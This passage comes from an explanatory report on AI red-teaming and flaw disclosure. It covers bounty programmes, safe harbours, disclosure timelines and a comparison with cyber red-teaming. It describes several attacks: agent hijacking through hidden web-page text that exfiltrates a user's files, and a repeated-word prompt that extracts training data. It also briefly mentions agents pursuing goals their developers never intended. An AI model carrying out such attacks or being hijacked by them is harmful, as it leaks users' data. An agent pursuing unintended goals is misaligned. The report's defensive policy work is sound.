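On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security bounty, which had rewarded 409 security flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new programme pays for harm that doesn't depend on a conventional security flaw. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) lists three areas:

- **Agents.** An attacker's text takes over a customer's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, or an OpenAI agent misbehaves in some other way that could plausibly cause material harm.
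- **Secrets.** A model reveals proprietary information, for example about its reasoning.
- **Accounts.** A user defeats the controls against automated use, or gets around a suspension or ban.

The third area shows how much permission matters. Getting past a ban, as Ines did at Tarn, could earn a reward from OpenAI.

For attacks that take over an agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This spares its staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but it excludes some serious flaws. For example, if hidden text on a popular web page takes over one in five visiting agents, and 1,000 customers' agents read the page, the attacker will control about 200 of them, but the 20% success rate is well below the threshold.

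The announcement doesn't give a number of attempts either. If a tester made only ten, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would still succeed at least five times about 37% of the time. One with a true rate of 60% would miss the threshold about 17% of the time. Testers whose success rates are close to the threshold would be wise to run many more attempts and submit all the results.

OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. A jailbreak with more serious consequences may qualify case by case, if it gives a direct path to harming users and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix it. Many jailbreaks have no such fix, so a tester can find a dangerous one and still earn nothing. SecurityWeek puts the top reward at $7,500, compared with $20,000 in the security bounty.

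Developers pay much more for the jailbreaks they fear most, but only to testers they have accepted. OpenAI has run private biology bounties since July 2025, when it opened applications to attack its ChatGPT agent. Its reward has since reached $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. An earlier round paid up to $25,000.

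Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that they take part, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may publish or reuse whatever they submit, indefinitely. There is good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it can still produce weapon instructions, but less reason once it is fixed, when other developers could learn from it. People outside the programme can report universal biology jailbreaks through a public form.

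### Fewer restrictions for vetted researchers

Anthropic gives testers accepted into its biology bounty free access to a "model alias", a separate label for the same model and safeguards that the public uses. The testers have permission to attack those safeguards, and the label lets Anthropic recognise their prompts as part of a test. Testers may use the alias only for authorised red-teaming. Anthropic doesn't expressly promise to keep their accounts open, but it would have little reason to suspend them for attacks it invited.

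OpenAI selects applicants for its network of outside red-teamers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI commissions each exercise and chooses who works on it, and that some members contribute only five to ten hours a year. Members get permission to test, but OpenAI largely decides what they test.

Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in other people's software. After criticism that the programme's secrecy rules could hinder defenders, Anthropic relaxed them. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that participants may now share findings with other companies' security teams, governments, software maintainers, journalists and the public. This gives them more freedom to publish than participants in Anthropic's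 biology bounty have. But the change applies to flaws in other software, so it doesn't help someone who wants to publish a flaw in Mythos itself.

In all these programmes the company chooses the researchers. Longpre et al. describe a strong impression among their colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to be accepted, and say that applicants without connections might never hear back. This impression comes from informal conversations, but a company can hardly disprove it without publishing its selection criteria and decisions.

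### Have companies punished testers?

The best-documented case involves Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the research without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and opening new accounts was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Southen and 22 others wrote the safe-harbour paper, which describes the suspensions, so this account is first-hand rather than independent.

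Longpre and colleagues say they also know of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research. They withhold the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check why the companies acted. All these reports predate March 2024, and the paper adds that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

Threats are harder to classify. Midjourney's terms warned users who knowingly infringed copyright, and cost it money, that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning wasn't aimed only at researchers, but a person testing whether the generator copies protected images would have reason to think it applied to them. In February 2024 OpenAI argued in court that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit. OpenAI was defending itself in that lawsuit, so its argument is a poor guide to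 how it would treat an independent tester, but it does show that a developer may call prompting hacking when that suits its case. Longpre and colleagues describe no lawsuit by an AI developer against a good-faith tester.

The rest of the evidence concerns fear. In conversations with the authors, fellow researchers described choosing milder attacks, working with text because images were more provocative, and showing results only to people they knew. The authors concede that their sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone who never started this kind of research. These accounts can't show how common such choices are, but they make clear that a company can discourage research without suspending anyone.

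Some researchers avoid the risk of losing an account by testing models they can download and run on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the independent work concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly for this reason. The most widely used products may therefore get less scrutiny than the models that are safest for researchers to study.

### Would attackers hide behind a safe harbour?

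The fact that anyone banned for asking how to make a nerve agent could claim to be a researcher is a weak argument against the legal safe harbour. The promise protects only people who obey the law, avoid harm and report what they find, and the developer can check all of that before deciding whether to sue. A claim for breach of contract is also unlikely to deter someone willing to build a chemical weapon.

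Account suspensions are a more serious matter because they stop misuse at once. If a developer had to wait for a reviewer's decision before suspending an account, an attacker could keep using it for weeks.

Longpre and colleagues propose preregistration to prevent this. Before starting, researchers would file a form with their names, institution, account key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When the developer's systems flag an account, staff look for a matching form and can suspend the account if they don't find one. Otherwise, they check whether the institution is recognised, whether the forbidden prompts match the plan and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. A developer that still has doubts may suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days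 to decide.

An attacker would gain very little from this arrangement, because he would need a recognised institution to vouch for him and the developer could still cut him off the same day. The form also keeps the number of cases manageable. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. A university could read the few from registered researchers, but not all of them.

Honest researchers would bear most of the burden. Southen, an artist with no listed institution, could not have met the first test on his own. Someone who appeals successfully may still lose a month's work. A company that reads the form learns what its critics are about to examine, so it could block those particular prompts before the critics publish. A university could reduce that risk by holding the forms itself and showing one to the developer only after it had flagged the researcher's account.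 But if the university is held responsible for misuse, it may turn down the riskiest projects, which are often the ones most worth doing.

Anthropic already has a lighter way to identify people testing for conventional security flaws. Its bounty rules require testers to open accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to each request, which helps Anthropic tell them apart from intruders. The same label could work for most jailbreak testing. An attacker could use it too, but that would draw attention to his prompts.

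A label isn't enough when the answer is dangerous, because the harm may occur as soon as the model replies. For biological and chemical weapons, developers have good reason to accept testers individually and give them a fixed set of questions. This danger doesn't justify the same restrictions on someone who tests for biased advice or lock-picking instructions.

Nobody yet knows how often attackers would try to exploit a safe harbour, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the question needs more empirical study. OpenAI has promised protection for some model research since January 2024, so it could provide some evidence by publishing how many suspended users said they were researchers and how many of those claims turned out to be false.

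## What happens after a tester finds a flaw?

A safe harbour protects testers while they look for flaws, but users are no safer until someone acts on the findings. Coordinated disclosure, in which a tester reports a flaw privately before publishing it, is about 30 years old in software security, according to Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). AI researchers have adopted it, along with its usual 90-day deadline, but AI developers often can't fix a flaw in that time, or at all.

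### How disclosure works for software

Suppose a researcher finds that a company's web server reveals its password file to anyone who requests an unusually long address. Coordinated disclosure would normally go like this:

1. She reports the flaw privately, with the software version and the exact request.
2. The company acknowledges the report and names someone to handle it.
3. Its engineers verify the flaw by sending the same request to the same version.
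4. They repair the code and check that the request no longer works.
5. The company or another authorised body gives the flaw a public identifier.
6. The company releases the update with a warning to customers, and the researcher publishes her account.

The identifier is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the US nonprofit MITRE manages. MITRE handles disputes and authorises other organisations to issue entries within their own field. Someone who finds a flaw in Apache software, for example, goes to the Apache Software Foundation first and can appeal to MITRE. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database also gives a standard product name, the type of weakness and a severity score. A hospital can use this information to check whether it runs the affected software and how urgently it needs the update.

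If the company doesn't reply or denies that there is a flaw, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC can contact the company, pass technical details between the two sides and alert other companies whose products share the flaw. It can't order a repair, but by default it publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the company has fixed it. The prospect of publication gives companies a reason to hurry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new reporting tool, cites research showing that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches.

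### Where the process strains for AI

Many testers don't know where to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% addressed AI security in their policies. A reporting channel doesn't guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues recall an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that an imperceptible change to a text's encoding could fool their language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

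An AI flaw is harder to verify because it may be a tendency. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of a way to get almost any message through is useful. Some failures are also unacceptable even once. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) found that many reports to AI companies concerned problems that don't scale, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that tricks a model. Companies can reasonably give those a low priority. But Cattell and colleagues warn that a company can also dismiss a valid report by claiming that the failure is within its model's normal error rate, and that outsiders can't check that claim.

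A developer may also change a hosted model without announcing a new version. If the flaw then disappears, the tester can no longer demonstrate it, so she needs to keep dated transcripts from the start of testing.

Repairing an AI model may mean retraining it, changing its design or withdrawing it from some uses. Software security has a few similar problems. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so companies block particular attacks and add other defences around the processor. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. For example, prompt injection would be a class, and one hidden sentence that hijacks a particular agent would be a vulnerability within it. A developer can then have a deadline for blocking that sentence, even if nobody knows how to stop prompt injection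 altogether.

The CVE identifier system covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which excludes some AI flaws. A chatbot's tendency to give worse advice to one ethnic group, for example, wouldn't qualify. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted only two entries for machine-learning flaws, excluding ordinary bugs in the supporting software. When researchers found a way around Cylance's AI malware detector, CERT/CC published a notice, but the flaw received no CVE entry. In 2025, however, Microsoft issued a CVE entry for an attack in which hidden instructions could extract data from its Copilot assistant.

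Publishing a flaw is riskier while the attack still works, because anyone can copy a jailbreak into a chat window. Customers of a hosted chatbot also have no update to install. They can only stop using it for certain tasks, and they can't decide which ones if the researcher keeps the flaw secret.

### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

In July 2023 researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly eventually made it produce other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200 and confirmed them by searching nine terabytes of public web text for matches.

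Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days, until 28 November, before publishing. The 50-day delay before the report was risky, because other researchers independently discovered the underlying trick in early August and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Luckily, they didn't realise that the odd text it produced was training data. Nasr's team hadn't realised this at first either, which may explain some of the delay.

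OpenAI patched the flaw, but blocking one kind of prompt doesn't remove what a model has memorised, so another prompt might still extract it.

According to Sinha and colleagues, later Google models had the same weakness. Google is unlikely to have left it in place for lack of warning. Seven of the ten researchers behind the attack were affiliated with Google DeepMind, so some of Google's researchers knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

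The claim needs qualifying, because in 2023 the attack worked on no other production model that Nasr and colleagues tried. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that they also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in 2024. The model drifted in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting text was verbatim training data. Google's model therefore had the same tendency, but an attacker would have gained little for the effort. Google may have judged the leak too small to delay a release, and the disclosure process did not require it to explain that decision.

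### A standard report and a shared centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for a standard AI flaw report and for disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and protect people who report flaws. It also proposes a shared centre to send each report to every organisation it concerns. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a similar centre, which would use tags to route reports to subscribers. For example, a report of a flaw in image generators could go to every subscribing company that makes them.

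Some of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or how the tester had accessed it, which developers need to know to reproduce a flaw. Only two included a question about public disclosure, although a developer has to act much faster if the attack will be public the next day.

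The new form begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the form stops and directs the tester to the proper authorities, because submitting the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise her answers determine which questions follow. A report on the repeated-word attack might have contained these entries:

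| Part of the report | Entry | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo | To test the right model |
| Date found | 11 July 2023 | To check what was running that day |
| Type | A malicious user could exploit it | To send it to the security team |
| Description and impact | Reveals memorised training data, possibly private | To judge how urgent it is |
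| Evidence | The prompt, the transcripts and the number of passages recovered | To reproduce the flaw and measure a repair |
| Publication plan | After 90 days | To plan the work |

The tester can download the finished report or send it in one step to developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC and public incident databases. Developers who receive the report don't have to answer. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. Several organisations have committed to connecting to it, but as of June 2026 it was available as a demonstration, and Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs.

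### Two days of flaw reports at DEF CON

Someone also has to decide whether a report is right. At the 2023 DEF CON event, participants looked for single examples of bad behaviour, according to its host, AI Village. In August 2024 the organisers instead asked for evidence of flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400.

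The panel most often rejected reports that showed one example of a known type of failure. It introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 reward, so the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. These changes frustrated one security engineer, but he learned to demonstrate patterns and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. The system logged every prompt and answer, so the panel could tell if someone had left out failed attempts.

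Some reports exposed a mistake by the host. The organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer.

The organisers deliberately claimed too much in OLMo's documentation, including support for all common uses, to give participants plenty to challenge. A policy researcher showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the panel changed the documentation to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues say this substantially reduces the likelihood of harm from responsible users. That seems optimistic, since the model can still give legal advice and many users will never read the documentation. Developers could also close many reports with little effort by editing the documentation.

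The panel compared judging each report to a small peer review, and some reports required legal or other specialist knowledge. A company with a popular chatbot would need many more reviewers, or a way to filter out people who have often submitted poor reports.

Cattell and colleagues had proposed an independent panel to settle disputes. The *FLARE-AI* paper describes the event as having one, but according to McGregor and colleagues, representatives of OLMo's own safety programme made the decisions, while volunteers helped participants argue their case. The event therefore showed that a cooperative developer can judge reports in public, but it didn't test what happens when a developer rejects a report and the tester appeals to someone independent.

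### A 90-day timeline with three developers

Suppose Ines, the fictional researcher from Ohio, finds that Tarn's AI agent will send its user's files to a stranger if it reads a certain sentence on a web page. She tests the attack using only her own accounts and files, and it works in 60 of 200 attempts. Within a week she finds that it also works on agents from two other fictional developers, Brack and Lorne. It works on Lorne's model only 4% of the time, but anyone can download that model.

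No AI rule sets the dates below. They are one reasonable way to divide up the 90 days.

| Day | Who acts | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ines | A private report to Tarn with the sentence, the model version, all 200 results and a publication date of day 90 |
| 3 | Tarn | An acknowledgement and a named contact |
| 7 | Ines | Her results for Brack and Lorne, and a request for CERT/CC to coordinate |
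| 8 | CERT/CC | The full report to Brack and Lorne, with the same publication date |
| 14 | Tarn | The result of its own test |
| 21 | Brack and Lorne | The results of theirs |
| 45 | All three developers | An account of what they have changed and what still fails |
| 60 | Ines | A retest, including reworded versions of the attack |
| 75 | Ines | A draft for the developers, who may ask her to withhold details and must say why |
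| 90 | Ines and the developers | Her publication, and their warnings to customers |

All three developers share one deadline because a detailed account of one developer's flaw could expose the others. If each had 90 days from its own notice, Tarn's deadline would come eight days before Brack's, and an account of Tarn's flaw would show attackers how to target Brack's customers. The shared deadline gives Brack and Lorne eight fewer days. If Ines waited until day 60 to tell them, they would lose two months.

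On day 21 Lorne replies that it tried the attack 20 times and saw no failure. This proves little, because if the true failure rate is 4%, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 attempts is 0.96^20, or about 44%. With 200 attempts the chance falls to about 0.03%, so CERT/CC can reasonably ask Lorne to run 200 before rejecting the report.

By day 60, Tarn has blocked the exact sentence, but a reworded version still works 12% of the time. Tarn should keep working on the variants and tell customers not to let the agent browse unfamiliar sites while it can open private files. Lorne can release a safer model but can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so its warning has to reach those people.

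If the reworded attack still works on day 90, Ines should publish which agents are affected, how often the attack succeeds and what users can do about it. She could withhold the exact wording of the attack for another 30 days, and longer only if CERT/CC agrees that a specific repair is coming. Customers would get a warning on time, even if the developers never find a complete fix. She should warn them sooner if criminals start using the attack or someone else publishes it.

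### Does AI need its own disclosure body?

A specialised body could take reports of flaws that the security reporting system was never designed to handle, such as biased advice or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. It could employ people who understand both statistics and the subject of the complaint. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, that would list these flaws as CVE lists security vulnerabilities. A new body might also be easier to find, since Longpre and colleagues report that few AI researchers know about CERT/CC and similar coordinators.

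Sinha and colleagues oppose separate centres because attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or the software around it. Ines's attack involves a web page, a language model and the agent's permission to open files. If AI and software flaws went to different bodies, she would have to choose one before anyone knew which part to repair. Existing institutions also have experience and contacts that a new one would take years to build, and they have already adapted to cloud computing. However, some of these authors work at the Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, so they are defending their own institution's role.

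A new body is harder to justify for attacks like Ines's, because a stolen file is a security problem whether a programming error or a hidden sentence caused it, and CERT/CC already knows how to bring rival companies together. The case for something new is stronger when no attacker is involved. Sending a report about biased medical advice to more people doesn't help much if none of them has the expertise or authority to judge it. An independent panel could judge such reports without a separate reporting system. CERT/CC could receive both kinds of report and refer those outside its expertise to the panel, but developers would have to agree beforehand to accept the panel's findings.

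## How far does AI red-teaming lag, and why?

Cybersecurity testers and their hosts normally agree on rules before an attack. None of the 99 papers in a review of AI red-teaming described such an agreement. The gap is narrower than the papers suggest, because evaluators who work under contract rarely publish their terms. Even so, the public AI terms leave out much of what a bank and its testers would agree on. Some causes of the gap will probably fade with time, but developers or lawmakers will have to address the rest.

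### What 168 papers report

Sinha and colleagues base much of their case on a systematic review that compared the 99 AI papers with 69 on cyber red-teaming. Six of the review's seven authors also wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. The review recorded which stages of an exercise each paper mentioned, and the table shows where the two groups of papers differed most clearly.

| Stage | What happens | AI papers that mention it | Cyber papers that mention it |
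|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | The host and the red team agree on goals, scope and rules | None | Some |
| Scanning | The testers look for machines and services they can reach | None | Some |
| Vulnerability analysis | They work out which weaknesses are worth attacking | None | Some |
| Cyber exploitation | They break in through ordinary software | None | Some |
| AI exploitation | They attack an AI model | All | None |

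*From Firewalls to Frontiers* doesn't explain how the 99 papers in its review were chosen, so readers can't tell how representative they are. If they were a random sample, finding none that describe a pre-engagement stage would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of AI red-teaming papers describe one.

The AI papers are at a disadvantage because the list of stages comes from cybersecurity. A researcher who types prompts into a chatbot has no network to scan. If she attacks an open model on her own computer, she also has no host to negotiate with, so skipping negotiation isn't a lapse.

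### What the papers leave out

Researchers usually publish because they have found a new attack. An agreement with the host isn't a new finding, so they may not mention it. Contracted evaluators often can't mention theirs. OpenAI's contract, for example, makes its own terms confidential.

Some AI red teams and hosts do agree on terms beforehand. METR signed an agreement before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 2026 review of 228 exercises and methods found that instructions for human testers often ruled out certain actions. Companies also divide duties internally. At Microsoft, for example, the AI red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to fix them (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025).

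The cybersecurity papers may make their field look better than it is. Papers about method tend to describe how a test should be done, and a firm working for a low fee may skip some steps.

The review is therefore good evidence that AI researchers seldom write about agreements with hosts, but weak evidence about how often contracted evaluators have them. The contents of the known agreements are a more useful measure, and by that measure AI red-teaming lags behind an ordinary penetration test. The published excerpts from OpenAI's contract leave out scope, stop conditions and liability, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's four break-ins set a scope.

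### Six early exercises

In an early survey of the field, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) searched news stories and company reports and found six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of its model Gopher, two by Anthropic, and the 2023 event at DEF CON.

Most of the red-teaming exercises had a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped this would encourage testers to try many kinds of attack. But some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so the harder kinds may have gone untested.

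Developers also differed in what they disclosed. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and the developer released the full set of 38,961 attacks in only one. After a test for national-security risks, Anthropic was still piloting a way to tell other affected organisations about the flaws. Developers usually revealed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on experts.

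Six exercises are a small sample, the companies chose what to make public, and much has changed since. But Feffer and colleagues also drew up questions for every red-team exercise, and several still have no standard answer, including who may read the report, who must fix the problems found, and how to hold them accountable.

### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters*, researchers from Syracuse University interviewed 17 red-teamers in China, whom they found online and through earlier interviewees. Of the 15 whose employers the paper gives, six worked at technology companies, five at universities, two at independent red-teaming companies and two on government projects. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

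The study found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, partly because of resistance and inertia inside the organisations. The interviewees were a small group recruited partly through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common these problems are, and specialist evaluators such as METR may work differently. But the interviewees' inexperience matters for accountability, because someone six months into the job is poorly placed to insist on a stop condition or a repair date.

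The paper also draws on earlier research, which found that launch deadlines push aside ethics work at technology companies and that reorganisations break up important working relationships. Companies also have a strong incentive to keep red-team results private, since publishing them could damage their reputation.

Broken relationships are especially dangerous when the terms are informal. METR's understanding with OpenAI about the purpose of the publication review depended on people at both organisations remembering and respecting it. OpenAI has since dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. A written term would still bind OpenAI after such a departure.

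### Would cyber rules impose the wrong structure?

Saying that AI red-teaming lags assumes that cybersecurity is the right model for it, and some people think it isn't. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, argues that AI models behave unpredictably, absorb unintended biases and respond to subtle manipulation, and that standard tests don't reliably detect these risks. She is a marketing manager at TrojAI, an AI security company, so she has a commercial reason to stress how AI differs. Sinha and colleagues describe a broader version of this view. Its supporters want separate disclosure centres and bounties for AI, and fear that cybersecurity rules would stifle the field while it is changing rapidly.

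This view is most persuasive when there is no attacker. Cyber red teams mainly worry about harm to the organisation that owns the system, but a chatbot that deepens a lonely user's depression harms the user, even if nobody has tampered with it. Many AI flaws also have no known fix. And if an AI agent pursues goals its developer never intended, the software under test is itself the adversary. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge these differences, but compare such an agent to a disloyal employee, a threat that security teams already plan for.

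They reply that attackers don't care which part of a system is weak, so a red team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is a poor imitation of a real attacker. They make the same reply to the idea of separate disclosure centres. They add that cyber red-teaming has absorbed new technology before, such as internet-connected household devices.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a similar position in *AI Red Teaming*. It reasons that AI systems are software, so the methods for testing them must fall within those for testing software. This does little to establish which tests AI systems need, because spreadsheets and aircraft autopilots are both software and need very different tests.

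*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) offers some practical evidence from a wargame. In its scenario, a swarm of drones guards a military base, and AI models help one person supervise them all. Both sides used a method from safety engineering. The defenders listed the losses they wanted to prevent, such as injuries or a failure to defend the base, and worked back to the system actions that could cause them. The attackers did much the same with incomplete knowledge of the design.

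The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and ten would have worked at least in part. Three of the attacks aimed to stop a drone from raising the alarm about an intruder:

- Intruders dress as friendly troops. This failed, because the defenders had planned to identify their own troops with special tags.
- Intruders wear printed patterns that confuse the drone's image-recognition model. Only a practical test could show whether this would work.
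- Someone creates an ambiguous signal elsewhere, and the drone leaves its route to investigate. This succeeded, because the defenders had planned nothing against it.

The decoy exploits a rule about when the drone should investigate and doesn't have to fool the image-recognition model, so a red team that tested only the model would probably have missed it. This supports Sinha and colleagues' case for testing whole systems. But Walsh and colleagues work at the same institute as several members of Sinha's team, and their wargame had no comparison team using a different method. It also didn't test whether cyber rules make hosts and red teams more accountable to each other.

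Majumdar and colleagues think that cybersecurity itself narrowed red-teaming by turning it into a purely adversarial exercise. In their view, a red team should start before anyone builds the system, asking whether the problem needs AI at all and whom a solution might hurt. That would catch mistakes that testing a finished product cannot undo. Such a team would also be much harder to hold to account, because a contract can specify which servers to attack but not which assumptions to question. Majumdar and colleagues still want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity's experience with testing and reporting, so their proposal adds to the cyber model without replacing it.

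The dispute concerns only some of the rules. Cybersecurity rules fit AI badly when they assume that an attack either works or doesn't, or that the host can repair every flaw by a deadline. But a named contact, a stop condition and a log of every attempt are useful for any technology, and AI developers can adopt them now while the argument about repairs continues.

### The people outside the contract

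Even a perfect contract between a host and a red team would leave out the people affected by the system. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* for red-teaming that centres on public involvement and addresses unequal power, according to a summary by Digital Government Hub.

Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, sells its chatbot to a city to answer questions about housing benefit. Tarn and its red team agree to test for jailbreaks and data leaks. The tenants would probably care most about wrong answers that cost them money, but nobody asks them, so the red team can meet every duty to Tarn and still miss the most common harm.

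Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI testing is also in English, and that few of the company employees who do it have much background in linguistics, law or ethics. A tenant who asks her question in Somali is therefore even less likely to benefit from the test.

A city's tenants can't all negotiate a contract, and some findings are too dangerous to share with them. Hosts can instead recruit testers from the groups a system affects. OpenAI had people test GPT-4o in 45 languages. But the host usually sets such testers' priorities, and *Organization Matters* found that vulnerable red-teamers were often marginalised. Tarn could go further by publishing the planned scope and letting a tenants' group add to it before the test. The group would also need a summary of the results and of any repairs Tarn declined to make.

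Cybersecurity isn't much of a model here, because a bank's customers don't help set the scope of its tests either. In the most important tests, a regulator acts on their behalf.

### Causes that time may cure

AI red-teaming is younger than cyber red-teaming, which Majumdar and colleagues trace to the US National Security Agency in the 1980s. Hired specialists known as "tiger teams" followed in the 1990s, and shared standards came much later.

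| Step | Cybersecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early red teams | 1980s | OpenAI has used outside teams for its major models since 2022 |
| Accreditation of testing companies | CREST, from 2006 | No equivalent |
| Government template for rules of engagement | NIST, by 2008 | None; guidance from the government institutes' network in July 2026 excludes red-teaming |
| Reusable safe-harbour wording | 2018 | HackerOne, January 2026 |

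Cybersecurity took about two decades to get from its early red teams to an accreditation scheme, and about three to get to reusable safe-harbour wording. AI red-teaming had its own safe-harbour wording within four years, so it isn't slow for its age. Its youth explains why it hasn't invented much of its own. But AI developers could read NIST's template from the start, so youth doesn't explain why the field hasn't copied more from cybersecurity.

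AI red-teaming lags partly because the people who know cybersecurity's template rarely meet the people who test models. The systematic review found that the two communities mostly have their own researchers, resources and conferences. As more products combine AI with ordinary software, security teams will have to test both, and the communities will probably mix.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, however, because Anthropic makes the standard promise not to sue for security flaws but has chosen to leave jailbreaks out of it.

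Better tools should help too. Cyber testers have large free collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, while Sinha and colleagues describe most open-source AI tools as research code that nobody regularly maintains. The supply is growing. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* identified 18 tools that can run tests on a model and five that help testers in other ways. If such tools automatically logged every attempt, as Sinha and colleagues recommend, hosts and testers would have a shared record even when their contract didn't mention one.

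AI testers also have no recognised qualification. They can take training such as the *Generative AI Red Teaming Masterclass (GAIRT)*, an online course listed in the US government's NICCS catalogue. Its listed objectives cover attacks, defences and ethics, but don't specifically include agreeing on scope or authority with a host. In cybersecurity, CREST requires a practical exam and a signed code of conduct. An exam in AI jailbreaking could be out of date within months, so a code of conduct would be easier to start with. Someone would still have to set up the scheme, and hosts would have to ask for it.

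Success in AI red-teaming often depends on judgement, and time will only partly solve that problem. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* calls the question of what counts as a failure "deeply subjective". At the 2024 DEF CON event, judges worked through the weekend to assess each report by hand. Cybersecurity testers and hosts also argue about how serious a flaw is, but they can usually agree on whether the testers got in. If AI red-teaming panels published their decisions, later testers and hosts could use them as precedents and would have fewer cases to argue about, but new kinds of harm would still cause disputes.

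### Causes that need a decision

In a survey cited by *Organization Matters*, 98% of leading experts on advanced AI at least somewhat agreed that developers should bring in external red teams. The remaining obstacles are mostly about the terms of that testing, which developers control.

One reason AI red-teaming lags is that it has no clear line between permitted and forbidden use. While a penetration tester gets a list of addresses, an AI tester gets a usage policy that forbids kinds of content, and people can disagree about whether a general account of how nerve agents work violates it. Cybersecurity had a similar problem before *Van Buren* narrowed US anti-hacking law in 2021, but hosts and testers were already writing their own limits into contracts. An AI developer can do the same by giving testers examples of answers that count as failures and answers that don't.

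Another reason for the lag is that a jailbreak looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal typed it. Penetration testers have a similar problem, which their logs help to solve. Labels like those Anthropic gives its bounty participants could help solve it for most jailbreak research.

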